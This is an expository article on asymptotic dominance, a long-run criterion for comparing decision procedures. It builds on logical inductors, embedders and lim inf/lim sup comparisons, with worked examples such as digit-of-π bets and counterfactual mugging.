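# Asymptotic dominance as a criterion for decision theories

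## Background: repeated decisions, environments that contain the agent, and limits

Asymptotic dominance is a criterion for judging decision procedures by their long-run performance. Each procedure picks an action in every round of an infinite sequence of problems. A procedure meets the criterion if no rival in a stated set keeps earning predictably more on average as the rounds accumulate.

The criterion came out of work on decision theory that began in 2016 around logical induction, a model of mathematical guesswork. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced the model that September. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes a reasoner that watches mathematicians, waits for proofs, and meanwhile guesses which claims will turn out to be true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave the full construction.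 The algorithm assigns probabilities but does not make decisions, so building an agent from it required adding a decision rule. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketched one such scheme ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor). Benson-Tilsen's *Desiderata for decision theory* lists performance in the limit and performance against classes of other agents among the possible standards for judging the results, and asymptotic dominance combines the two.

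### Why one decision is a poor test

Decision theory usually assumes that an agent has already drawn every consequence of what it knows. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate what this assumption leaves out with an observer who can read a computer's program but is unsure of its output. The observer may be unsure because the input came from an unseen coin toss, or because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π and the observer has not had time to work it out. More thinking can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, which standard probability theory does not allow. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, and a statement can never be less probable than something that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

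Suppose someone offers a bet on that digit that pays 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that has not computed the digit sensibly calls "not a 7". If the digit is a 7, the agent earns nothing, while a rival that calls "7" on every question earns 1. A score based on this round alone would rank the worse procedure higher. Requiring the correct call would not help, because the agent would need to have already computed the digit.

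An endless series of such bets, on later and later digits, is a fairer test. If one digit in ten is a seven, as appears to be the case, the rival's long-run average is 0.1 and the agent's is 0.9, and a single lucky round doesn't change either. The agent also has time to learn. If it earns nothing in its first million rounds because it hasn't yet learned the pattern, this lowers its average by at most 0.001 at round one billion, and by less and less after that.

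Because of this leniency, an agent that plays badly for a billion rounds and well ever after gets the same grade as one that plays well from the start. The grade therefore gives no information about play in any particular finite stretch. The test also depends on the rounds continuing, so its leniency doesn't extend to a mistake that ends the game or spoils all later rounds.

### Agents, embedders and rivals

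In this literature, an agent is a rule that outputs an action, or a probability distribution over actions, in each round. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a 2018 account of the algorithm built around the criterion, defines the rule as a sequence of computable functions, one per round, that each take the current probabilities of mathematical statements as input. Every round ends with a payoff between 0 and 1. This fixed range prevents a single enormous payoff from outweighing all the others in the average.

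Comparing an agent with a rival requires the payoff the rival would have received, but only the agent actually played. In a video game, that payoff is easy to find because the game is a function from button presses to results, and we can run it on other presses. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment has no such function. It takes one action, and that action is just another fact about the environment. If the agent can foresee its own choice, the alternative has probability zero, so the expected payoff conditional on the alternative is 0/0.

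Their example of how badly this can go is an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches for a proof of some statement of the form "taking the 5 yields x, taking the 10 yields y". If it finds a proof with x larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "taking the 5 yields 5, and taking the 10 yields 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5. That would make P true, because the 5 does yield 5 and the part about the 10 holds vacuously when the agent doesn't take it. A theorem of Martin Löb (1955) applies here. Whenever a theory can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So the proof exists, and an agent with enough time to search takes the $5.

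An embedder removes the gap by stipulation. It is a function that takes an agent, or only the agent's action, places it in the problem, and returns a payoff. There is often more than one reasonable way to do the placing, as a small problem with two actions shows. Call the actions "hold" and "grab". In each round a predictor reads the agent's program and forms a probability p that the program will hold. The payoff is 0.9 × p, plus 0.1 if the agent grabs. (This is a tamer version of a problem called agent simulates predictor, where the stakes are $1,000 for one action and $1,000,000 times the predicted probability of the other.)

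Suppose the predictor reads simple programs perfectly and the agent's program always holds, earning 0.9 a round. What a rival program that always grabs would have earned in its place depends on the embedder. If the embedder gives the rival's whole program to the predictor, the predictor sets p to 0 and the rival earns 0.1. If the embedder changes only the action, the predictor still reads the original program, p stays at 1, and the rival earns 1.0. The rival is therefore far worse than the agent under the first embedder and slightly better under the second. Nothing observed in the actual rounds determines which embedder to use, so the choice is part of the problem statement.

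A claim that an agent is good must specify the rival class, which is the set of agents whose payoffs serve as the benchmark. Here the class might contain only "always hold" and "always grab". Adding a program that alternates, or one that consults a table of past rounds, makes the test stricter.

### Lim inf and lim sup

A long-run comparison needs a notion of where a sequence of numbers ends up, and some sequences never settle. Take

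2, −1/2, 4/3, −1/4, 6/5, −1/6, …

in which the terms in odd positions are 1 + 1/n and those in even positions are −1/n. The odd terms sink towards 1 and the even terms climb towards 0, so there is no single limit. Two weaker notions still apply. From the first term on, the lowest value is −1/2; from the third term on it is −1/4; from the fifth, −1/6. These floors rise towards 0, and 0 is the lim inf of the sequence. The highest values from the same starting points are 2, 4/3 and 6/5. They fall towards 1, which is the lim sup. A bounded sequence always has both, and it has an ordinary limit exactly when they agree.

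The lim inf here is 0 although every second term is negative. A sequence can be negative infinitely often and still have a lim inf of at least zero, provided that the negative terms shrink to zero. Changing the first million terms would not change the lim inf. Both features carry over to dominance. Agent a dominates agent b on an embedder when the average of a's payoffs minus b's over the rounds so far has a lim inf of at least zero. Like the sequence above, this average can fail to converge, for instance when two agents take turns earning more over ever longer stretches.

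### Computable and limit-computable

A function is computable if some program stops with the right answer on every input. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

A simple procedure nevertheless reaches the right answer eventually. It starts with the guess "does not halt", runs the program one step at a time, and changes the guess to "halts" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once, and the final guess is always correct. But while the guess is "does not halt", the procedure gives no way to tell whether it is final, because even after a trillion steps the program may stop on the next one.

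Quantities obtainable in this way are limit-computable, meaning that a program can compute them by changing its output finitely many times, without signalling which change is the last. For a real number such as a probability, the successive outputs must instead converge to the true value. Every computable quantity is limit-computable, but the halting problem shows that the converse fails. A rule whose action is only limit-computable can be defined mathematically, but no ordinary program can carry it out on schedule, because an agent that has to act in round n needs an output in round n.

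### Logical inductors

A procedure similar to the halting one applies to mathematical statements in general. It gives every statement probability 0, searches through all proofs, and raises a statement's probability to 1 once it finds a proof. In the limit, it is right about every provable statement. But it is useless as a guide to action, because the agent has to choose before the proof is found. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted probabilities that become reasonable before then, and obtained them from an analogy with a stock market.

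Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner posts a price for every share, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 0.75. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a finite list of proven statements. Traders are strategies that use the price history to produce orders each day, buying and selling at the posted prices. Only efficient traders count, meaning those for which the time needed to compute the strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

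Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears on some day t, the trader could lose everything spent so far, which is 50 cents times the number of days. From day t on, every share is worth a dollar, so each further purchase brings a certain gain of 50 cents. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss is limited while its profit grows without limit. In general, we calculate every value that a trader's cash and shares could have on each day, given the statements proven by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never drop below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

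Traders can profit without any opinion on which statements are true. Suppose φ and ψ can never be proved or disproved, but there is a proof that at least one of them is true. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares that will together be worth at least $10 once that proof appears. Traders can exploit prices that allow this day after day, and their trading pushes the prices of related statements toward consistency.

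A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists for any theorem prover of this kind. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, the statement that the program outputs one of these three values on input n is easy to write down but may take very long to verify. The price of the nth statement on day n still approaches $1 as n grows, because otherwise an efficient trader could profit by buying these statements cheaply and waiting for them to be verified. The price of each individual statement also converges over time. Its price on any given day is computable, but the limit is in general only limit-computable.

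An agent that uses such prices will sometimes need a probability for its own behaviour, which can lead to paradox. One example is a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price under 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, no price would balance the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. If there is one such statement per day, their prices converge to 50 cents, too close for any efficient trader to tell which side they are on.

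All of these guarantees concern the long run. If we set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23, the altered sequence is still a logical inductor. An agent that relies on the prices therefore has no guarantee from them on any single day, which is a further reason not to judge it by what it does on one day.

Payoffs are numbers and not statements, but a market in statements can price them too. For a payoff X between 0 and 1, take four shares, in the statements "X is above 0", "X is above 1/4", "X is above 1/2" and "X is above 3/4", and let each pay 25 cents instead of a dollar. Together they pay out X, rounded up to the next quarter. If the four probabilities are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the bundle costs 60 cents, and the expected payoff is 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expectation on day t in the same way with t steps in place of four:

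Eₜ(X) = (1/t) × [ Pₜ(X > 0) + Pₜ(X > 1/t) + … + Pₜ(X > (t−1)/t) ]

where Pₜ is the price on day t. "Expected payoff at time t" always means this price. It exists for rivals that nobody has ever run: once an embedder fixes what "always grab" would earn against the predictor, that payoff is a fact about programs, and the market has a price for it on every day.

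## The definition and what it does and does not rank

The inequality behind the criterion appears in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*. Agent a dominates agent b on embedder E if

lim sup (1/t) × [ (E₁(b) − E₁(a)) + (E₂(b) − E₂(a)) + … + (Eₜ(b) − Eₜ(a)) ] ≤ 0  as t → ∞

where Eᵢ(a) is the payoff of round i with a's action for that round in the problem, and Eᵢ(b) is the payoff with b's action in its place. The square bracket holds b's total lead over a after t rounds, and dividing by t gives the average lead per round. That average may stay above zero forever, provided it shrinks towards zero.

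This condition is equivalent to the one in the background section, which used the lim inf of a's lead. Let Dₜ be a's average lead after t rounds, so b's is −Dₜ. From any given round on, the supremum of −Dₜ is minus the infimum of Dₜ, because negating numbers reverses their order. Letting the starting round go to infinity gives lim sup (−Dₜ) = −lim inf Dₜ, so lim sup (−Dₜ) ≤ 0 exactly when lim inf Dₜ ≥ 0.

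The condition requires that, for any tolerance ε above zero, b's average lead per round eventually stays at or below ε. A total lead of 0.01 × t breaks the condition, since it fails for every ε below 0.01. A total lead of √t satisfies it because the average lead keeps falling toward zero. After a million rounds, the total lead is 1,000, but the average is only 0.001 per round.

Embedders may use random bits, which makes the payoffs random too. If each round draws fresh bits, then by the law of large numbers the difference between the average actual payoff and the average expected payoff converges to zero with probability 1, so we get the same verdict whichever we put into the formula.

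### One rival or many, one embedder or many

The inequality compares two agents on one embedder. Most claims that a decision procedure is good are broader, and they extend this comparison in different ways.

Dominance over a rival class means that a dominates each b in the class. With a finite class, there is a single round after which a trails none of its rivals by more than ε. With an infinite class, there may be no such round. For example, suppose the rivals are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and rival k earns 1 in each of its first k rounds and 0 afterwards. An agent that always earns 0 dominates every rival, because rival k's average lead is k/t once t has passed k, and this shrinks to zero. Yet at every round t, rival t has earned 1 in each round so far and the agent has earned nothing.

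It is much harder for one agent to dominate its rivals on every embedder than for each embedder to have some agent that dominates its rivals there, because the second condition allows a different agent for each embedder. Suppose one embedder always gives a payoff of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and another does the reverse. To dominate "always left" on the first, an agent must play right in a vanishing share of rounds. To dominate "always right" on the second, it must play left in a vanishing share. An agent that plays the same sequence on both cannot meet both conditions, because the two shares add up to 1. An agent that sees its payoffs can meet both by trying left once and switching to right if it gets 0, which loses at most one round's payoff.

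*Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, a critique of asymptotic decision theory (ADT), describes the theory as two algorithms, which correspond to these two claims. The first takes the embedder as an input and copies the strategy with the highest expected payoff in it, so it is a different agent for each embedder. The second has only a set of candidate embedders and must learn which of them to pass to the first. Benson-Tilsen sets an even broader requirement, that a good procedure should do as well as any other policy in any environment where success depends only on an agent's actions. What this requires depends heavily on which environments count as fair in this sense.

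### States and rounds

In decision theory's older notion of dominance, one act dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world (most textbooks add that it must do better in at least one). In the hold-and-grab problem, the payoff is 0.9 × p, plus 0.1 for grabbing, where p is the predictor's probability. If we take the states to be the values of p, "grab" dominates "hold" in this older sense, because grabbing pays 0.1 more for each fixed p.

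If the embedder changes only the action, asymptotic dominance gives the same ranking as the older notion, because the embedder also holds p fixed while the action varies. If the embedder gives the whole program to the predictor, the ranking reverses and "always hold" dominates "always grab".

The older notion also fails if the other act does better in even one state, whereas asymptotic dominance can hold when the rival does better in infinitely many rounds.

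*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) combines the two ideas for agents that learn while playing against an adversary. Its definition uses the probability, at each time t, that the agent picks an action that is dominated by a margin δ on the record up to then. The agent is "domination-avoiding" if, for every adversary and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 for which the lim sup of the running average of these probabilities is at most ε. The 2018 definition also uses a lim sup of running averages, but it measures how much payoff the agent loses rather than how often it picks a dominated action.

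### Which pairs of agents it ranks

On a fixed embedder, every agent dominates itself, since the differences are all zero. The relation is also transitive. Suppose a dominates b and b dominates c. In each round,

Eᵢ(a) − Eᵢ(c) = [Eᵢ(a) − Eᵢ(b)] + [Eᵢ(b) − Eᵢ(c)]

so a's average lead over c is the sum of the other two average leads. For any ε, both of those are eventually above −ε/2, and their sum is then above −ε. Hence a dominates c. The argument needs the same embedder at both steps. That a beats b on one problem and b beats c on another implies nothing about a and c.

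Two different agents dominate each other exactly when their average difference converges to zero. For example, an agent that plays at random for a million rounds and then copies its rival ties with that rival. Agent a ranks strictly above b if a dominates b and b does not dominate a. When a dominates b, a strict ranking requires only that the lim sup of a's average lead be above zero. So a can rank strictly higher even if its average lead repeatedly shrinks to almost nothing for long stretches before returning.

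Some pairs have no ranking. Suppose an embedder gives a reward of 1 for the right choice between "left" and "right" and 0 for the wrong one. The correct choice is left in round 1, right in the next two rounds, left in the next four, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The table compares "always left" with "always right".

| Rounds | Correct action | Total lead of "always left" at the end | Average lead |
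|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | +1 | +1.000 |
| 2–3 | right | −1 | −0.333 |
| 4–7 | left | +3 | +0.429 |
| 8–15 | right | −5 | −0.333 |
| 16–31 | left | +11 | +0.355 |
| 32–63 | right | −21 | −0.333 |
| 64–127 | left | +43 | +0.339 |

At the end of each right block, the total lead is 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + … − 2ᵏ = (1 − 2ᵏ⁺¹)/3 after 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 rounds, an average of exactly −1/3. At the ends of the left blocks, the average falls towards +1/3. The average therefore has a lim inf of −1/3 and a lim sup of +1/3, so "always left" doesn't dominate "always right". Reversing the signs shows that "always right" doesn't dominate "always left" either.

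The averages stay apart because the blocks double in length, making each one as long as all the earlier blocks combined. If every block had ten rounds instead, neither agent's total lead would ever exceed ten, so the average lead would go to zero and the two would tie.

So a class may have no member that dominates all the others, even when it has only two members, though an agent outside the class may dominate both. A program that counts rounds and has the block pattern built in earns 1 every round and dominates both. A cruder program, which each round copies whichever of the two has the larger total so far, also dominates both, although it keeps copying the old leader for roughly the first third of each block, until the old leader's head start is gone. If it plays left when the totals are equal, it loses an extra point at the tie in every right block, so it is 1 point behind the larger total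 after round 3, 2 points after round 15 and 3 after round 63. This gap grows without limit, but so slowly that it is only 10 points at round one million, and the average gap per round goes to zero.

### What averaging forgives

An agent can dominate a rival even if its total loss relative to that rival grows without limit and anyone can predict which rounds it will lose. For example, suppose the rival earns the full payoff of 1 in every round, and the agent does too, except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and the later powers of two, where it earns 0. By round 1,024 the agent has lost 11 times, an average loss of 0.011 a round. By round 1,048,576 it has lost 21 times, an average loss of 0.00002 a round.

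An agent can fail far more often than that and still pass. Suppose each failure lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and nothing makes up for it. The agent then passes exactly if the share of failures among the first t rounds shrinks to zero as t grows. An agent that fails in every prime-numbered round passes because this share does go to zero, though slowly. It is about 0.078 at round one million, after 78,498 failures, and still about 0.051 at round one billion.

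Averaging also lets gains in some rounds offset losses in others. Suppose one agent is right in the odd-numbered rounds and wrong in the even ones, and its rival is the reverse. Each loses half of all rounds by the full margin, yet they tie on average. A stricter test can reveal this fault by adding a third agent that is right in every round. That agent leads both by 0.5 on average, so neither dominates it. Adding rivals cannot reveal the fault in the powers-of-two agent, because even a perfect rival gains almost nothing on it on average.

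Because gains in some rounds can offset losses in others, dominance can reverse when some rounds are removed. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* discusses counterfactual mugging played on the digits of π. In each round, a reliable predictor, Omega, looks at the next digit. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. Half of the digits appear to be even, so always paying averages $4,950 a round while always refusing averages nothing, and paying dominates refusing. (Rescaling the money to payoffs between 0 and 1 leaves the comparison unchanged.) If only the rounds with an even digit are kept, the payer loses $100 every time and the refuser loses nothing, so refusing dominates paying, even though an agent facing Omega's request is in the same situation as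 before.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior, the probabilities a Bayesian starts from, and suggests using the broader sequence as a rule of thumb when there is no reason not to. This is sensible, but a verdict of dominance applies to a whole sequence of problems and doesn't carry over to the individual problems in it.

The same post states the assumption that the effects of early mistakes fade as an explicit condition called "tail-dependence". It requires that if two strategies act alike from some round on, and one has a long-run average payoff, the other has the same one. The embedders of the 2018 definition meet this condition because each takes only the current round's action as input. For the same reason, they can't represent a problem in which an opening move decides everything that follows. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved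 Writeup)* lists this as a weakness of the theory, since general environments involve sequences of choices that depend on each other.

### The round-by-round version

A stricter criterion drops the average and requires

lim inf (Eₜ(a) − Eₜ(b)) ≥ 0

so that, for each ε, there is a last round in which b beats a by more than ε. The powers-of-two agent fails this test, because its loss of 1 keeps coming back.

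An agent that passes the strict test also passes the averaged one. Given ε > 0, let N be a round after which a never loses by more than ε/2. Over the first N rounds, a can fall behind by at most N in total, since payoffs lie between 0 and 1. At any later round t, a's average lead is therefore at least −N/t − ε/2, which is above −ε once t exceeds 2N/ε. If N is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, that happens after round 200,000. The powers-of-two agent is a counterexample to the converse.

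The strict test is too harsh when applied to actual payoffs. In the bets on the digits of π, if sevens keep turning up, a rival that always calls "7" beats an agent that always calls "not a 7" by the full margin infinitely often. The agent therefore fails the strict test, even though it earns nine times as much as the rival.

This difficulty disappears when expected payoffs replace actual ones, and the strict test becomes useful as a step in a proof. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), a follow-up to the 2018 definition, uses it this way. Its theorem gives conditions under which the ADT agent does at least as well, on average in the long run, as an agent that knows the true embedder and copies whichever member of a finite list it expects to earn most there. The proof first establishes the round-by-round statement for expected payoffs, then uses it to derive the final result, which is only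 about averages. To get from expected to actual payoffs, the proof has to assume that the average gap between them shrinks to zero for both agents.

A similar choice arises in the theory of agents that learn by acting in an unknown environment. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined a strong standard, under which the agent's shortfall from the best achievable future reward must vanish over time, and a weak one, under which only the average shortfall must vanish. They proved that no agent can meet the strong standard. For certain ways of discounting future rewards, some agent meets the weak one, but it is not computable. Their setting differs in that an agent's past actions affect the rewards still available to it. Still, the result is a good reason to expect that a standard that must hold in every late round will often be impossible to meet.

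According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the guarantees of the earliest version of ADT covered only embedders whose payoff converges to a single number whenever the agent's behaviour converges. This excluded most games, including predicting a sequence of bits, where the payoff of a fixed guess fluctuates because the guess is right in some rounds and wrong in others. A comment under *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* adds that the early theory could handle only problems whose best strategy is to make the same move each time. Taking the limit of the average payoff instead allows strategies that vary from round to round.

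### Why lim inf and not lim or lim sup

The definition uses the lim inf of the average lead rather than an ordinary limit, which would be simpler but does not always exist. In the problem with doubling blocks, the program that knows the pattern earns 1 in every round and is never behind "always left". Its average lead swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so it has no limit, and a definition that required a limit of at least zero would leave the two programs unranked. The lim inf of the lead is 1/3, so the program that knows the pattern ranks higher.

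Assuming that limits exist makes some theorems easier to prove. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* proposes an agent that follows whichever strategy has the best average so far and switches only when another is ahead by more than a fixed margin. If every strategy's average converges, the agent eventually stops switching and ends up within that margin of the best. On the doubling blocks, an agent with any margin below 1/3 never stops switching, and the theorem doesn't apply.

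Replacing lim inf Dₜ ≥ 0 with lim sup Dₜ ≥ 0 would instead rank every pair. An agent would dominate another if it drew nearly level infinitely often, however far it fell behind in between. "Always left" and "always right" would therefore dominate each other, even though each is a third of a point per round behind at the end of every second block.

The lim sup version would also not be transitive, as adding two safe actions to the problem shows. One always pays 0.4 and the other always pays 0.6. The average payoff of "always left" swings between about 1/3 and 2/3. The 0.4 agent would dominate "always left" because it is ahead whenever that average is near 1/3, and "always left" would dominate the 0.6 agent because it is ahead whenever its average is near 2/3. But the 0.4 agent would not dominate the 0.6 agent, since it gets 0.2 less in every round. Under the lim inf definition, "always left"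 is not ranked against either safe agent, and the 0.6 agent dominates the 0.4 agent, as it should.

Mathematicians who study long-run averages use the lim inf for a similar reason. In *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008), a decision maker can guarantee a payoff x if some sequence of choices gives average payoffs whose lim inf is at least x. The average up to any late enough round is then at least x or negligibly below it. By this standard, "always left" guarantees 1/3 on the doubling blocks.

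Giving each agent such a score separately and comparing the scores would rank every pair of agents transitively, but it would compare the agents' worst moments, which may fall in different rounds. "Always left" and "always right" would tie at 1/3, and the 0.4 agent would rank above both, even though "always left" is ahead of it by about 0.27 a round at the end of every left block. Asymptotic dominance subtracts the payoffs within each round before taking any limit, so one agent can rank above another only if it does at least about as well at every late date.

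## What "predictably" means

The round-by-round test, too harsh on actual payoffs, becomes workable if it uses what the agent expected when it chose. Let Uₜ(a) be the payoff of round t with agent a in the problem, and let Uₜ(b) be the payoff with rival b in its place. Let Eₜ be the expectation that the prices of a's own logical inductor give on day t. (From here on, E stands for this expectation and no longer for an embedder.) The criterion then requires, for every b in the rival class,

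lim inf Eₜ[Uₜ(a) − Uₜ(b)] ≥ 0  as t → ∞

A round is a predictable loss if a rival's expected earnings, according to a's logical inductor, exceed a's by some fixed margin. The inequality holds exactly when, for each rival and each margin, there are only finitely many such rounds. Expected losses can recur forever only if they shrink to zero, as a loss of 1/t in round t does.

The expected gap is a's expected payoff minus b's. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's expectations become additive in the limit, so this difference is a sensible estimate of the gap.

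This version does not average over rounds, so a good round cannot make up for a bad one. Two agents that take turns being right tie on average, but each predictably loses to the other. An agent that fails in every round numbered by a power of two also fails this test, because the prices come to reflect such a simple pattern.

### Why the prices cannot stay wrong

If an agent could set its prices however it liked, it could pass by always expecting to do well. A logical inductor can't do this because no efficient trader can exploit its prices. For example, suppose the prices give a and b an expected payoff of 0.6 each in every round whose number is a perfect square, but b averages 0.7 over those rounds and a averages 0.5. An efficient trader could exploit those prices.

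To profit from this, a trader must first pick out the rounds. It can use any rule that takes polynomial time to compute from the round number and the price history, and checking for a perfect square is fast enough. Rounds are recognisable if such a rule can pick them out. If the rule depends on prices, it must do so continuously. For example, to act when some price exceeds 0.50, a trader can trade nothing at or below 0.50, the full amount from 0.51 up, and a proportional amount in between.

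On each of the chosen days, the trader buys b's payoff and sells a's, using the bundles of shares that price a payoff. Both trade at 60 cents, so the position costs nothing. Once both payoffs are known, it is worth x = Uₜ(b) − Uₜ(a), apart from a rounding error of at most 1/t. On average, x is 0.2.

The trader must also limit its risk, because b may do badly for a long time before its advantage shows. Let it start with $1 and stake a tenth of its current wealth each time. Its wealth is then multiplied by 1 + 0.1x, which is never below 0.9, so it can never lose more than the original dollar. For any y between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + y) is at least y − y². After n settled rounds with an average x of 0.2, the logarithm of its wealth is therefore at least

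0.1 × 0.2n − 0.01n = 0.01n

After 1,000 settled rounds, the trader has at least e¹⁰ dollars, or about $22,000. It exploits the market because its profit can grow without limit while its possible loss is limited. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the prices can't stay at 0.6 each. The same conclusion follows if b's average lead sometimes drops below 0.2 but keeps returning to it, because the trader has at least e^(0.01n) dollars each time the lead returns.

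Smaller errors can last longer. If the average error is 0.01, the best stake by this estimate is 0.005 of current wealth, and the logarithm of wealth grows by only 0.000025 a round. The trader then needs 400,000 settled rounds to be sure of the same $22,000.

### Prompt feedback

The trader in this argument has to know how its last trade turned out before it makes the next one, since each stake depends on its current wealth. The corresponding theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, which they call "Expectation Unbiasedness From Feedback", makes this condition explicit. Let Xₜ be the payoff gap in round t, and let wₜ be a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient rule assigns to the round. The weights must add up to infinity, and they must be zero except on rounds spaced widely enough that a program can work out the result of each one in time proportional to the number of the next. Then

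[w₁(E₁X₁ − X₁) + … + wₜ(EₜXₜ − Xₜ)] / (w₁ + … + wₜ) → 0

In words, the average error of the prices goes to zero on every recognisable set of rounds with prompt feedback.

On any such set of rounds, a's actual average lead over b is its expected average lead minus the average error. If, for any margin, a has no predictable losses to b beyond some date, then its expected average lead has a lim inf of at least zero. The average error tends to zero, so a's actual average lead also has a lim inf of at least zero. If the result of every round is available before the next one, the set can include all rounds, and a dominates b under the 2018 definition. Conversely, if a expects to lose by 0.1 throughout an infinite recognisable set of rounds with prompt feedback, its actual losses there also average at least 0.1 in the long run.

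Without prompt feedback, the guarantee is weaker. The average error must keep returning close to zero, but it need not stay there. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on statements. The statements in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a certain digit of π is even. These digits are so far into π that no reasoner can compute them in time.

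A price of 50 cents is right for each of these statements. But if the 1,000 statements in the fourth block are all true, the prices of the first 1,111 statements were too low by an average of at least 40 cents, and if they are all false, the prices were too high by at least as much. No trader can profit from this, because it would have to place all its bets on a block before learning whether any statement in that block is true.

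If an agent bets "odd" throughout the fourth block and the digit is even, it loses 1,000 rounds in a row to a rival that always bets "even", but none of these losses is predictable. So when feedback is slow, an agent can meet the expected-payoff criterion without dominating the rival on actual payoffs.

### Betting on digits of π

Suppose in round t an agent must say whether digit number 10ᵗ of π is odd or even. It earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Known methods of computing this digit take at least roughly 10ᵗ steps, which outgrows every polynomial in t. The agent can't compute the digit in time, so it says "odd" in every round.

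Whether this is a good strategy depends on whether anyone could efficiently do better. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of statements pseudorandom if every efficient way of selecting statements from it, including ways that use the market prices, yields the same proportion of true ones. They proved that the price of each new statement in such a sequence approaches that proportion. Nobody has proved that the digits of π behave like this, but if they do, and half of these digits are even, the price of "the digit is even" approaches 50 cents.

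The expected payoffs of the agent and the rival "always say even" both approach 0.5, so the expected gap between them shrinks to zero. The agent still loses to this rival by the full margin of 1 in about half of all rounds, but none of these losses is predictable in the long run.

The result is different for a rival that computes each digit before answering. For every t, the statement "this rival's answer is correct" is a theorem that is quick to write down but very slow to check. Its price in round t therefore approaches $1, as the prices of true statements about a slow program's output do. The price of "this rival will say even" stays near 50 cents, so the agent can expect the rival to be right without knowing what it will say. In every late round, the agent's expected payoff is about 0.5 lower than the rival's, which makes each of those rounds a predictable loss.

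If an agent has to answer in polynomial time, it makes little sense to blame it for losing to rivals that can compute for longer. The criterion becomes reasonable again if we restrict the rival class to programs with the same time limit. So when we say that an agent has no predictable losses, we also need to say how much computation its rivals may use.

Whether a loss is predictable also depends on the traders' time limit. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience, and they note that a stricter limit, such as a multiple of n² steps, would give a faster but less capable inductor. Suppose a and b each win half of all rounds, and finding out which of them will win round t takes t³ steps. If traders can use t³ steps, the prices will come to show b's wins in advance, and those rounds are predictable losses for a. If traders are limited to t² steps, both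 expected payoffs may stay at 0.5, and a passes the criterion.

The result also depends on when the expectation is formed. In counterfactual mugging on the digits of π, always paying earns more on average than always refusing. But by the time Omega asks for the $100, the agent knows that the digit is even and expects the refuser to come out $100 ahead. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this margin is about 0.01, and it recurs in about half of all rounds. "Always pay" therefore fails the expected-payoff criterion against "always refuse". "Always refuse" also fails against "always pay", because the payer is ahead in the rounds with odd digits. If we instead use expectations formed before the digit was known, the payer is ahead by $4,950 in every round and passes.

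*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* draws the same contrast. Asymptotic decision theory treats the digit as settled and refuses to pay, while the paper's own best-average-so-far rule pays.

### Actions that are never tested

Accurate prices do not guarantee good choices. An agent without an embedder may try to judge an action by its conditional expected payoff, the payoff the agent expects given that it takes the action. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant applies this rule to the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, with payoffs of 0.5 and 1. The agent takes the $5 if the $5 has the higher conditional expected payoff, and the $10 otherwise. We would like its choices to converge to the $10, but for some logical inductors they don't.

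The trouble comes from bets that are void if the agent doesn't take the action. A trader can build such a bet from ordinary shares. Let ψ be "the agent takes the $10" and φ be "the payoff is 1". Someone who buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.3 of a share of ψ ends up with one of three results:

- If the agent takes the $5, both shares are worthless and the position pays nothing.
- If it takes the $10 and the payoff is 1, the position pays 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
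- If it takes the $10 and the payoff is lower, the position loses 0.3.

The position costs nothing to enter exactly when the conditional price of φ given ψ is 0.3.

Suppose a wealthy trader holds the conditional price at 0.3 by repeatedly offering the other side of this bet. The agent compares 0.3 with 0.5 and takes the $5, so the bet is void and the trader loses nothing. The trader needs only enough money to cover its possible loss until the agent's choice is confirmed, and it can reuse that money in later rounds. Other traders may know that the $10 pays more, but their bets are void too, so they never earn the money they would need to push the price up.

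The prices here are not biased in the sense of the feedback theorem, because each position costs nothing and pays nothing. A commenter on Garrabrant's post points out that a high probability of taking the $10 is not enough to make the trader lose money, because the agent has to actually take it some of the time.

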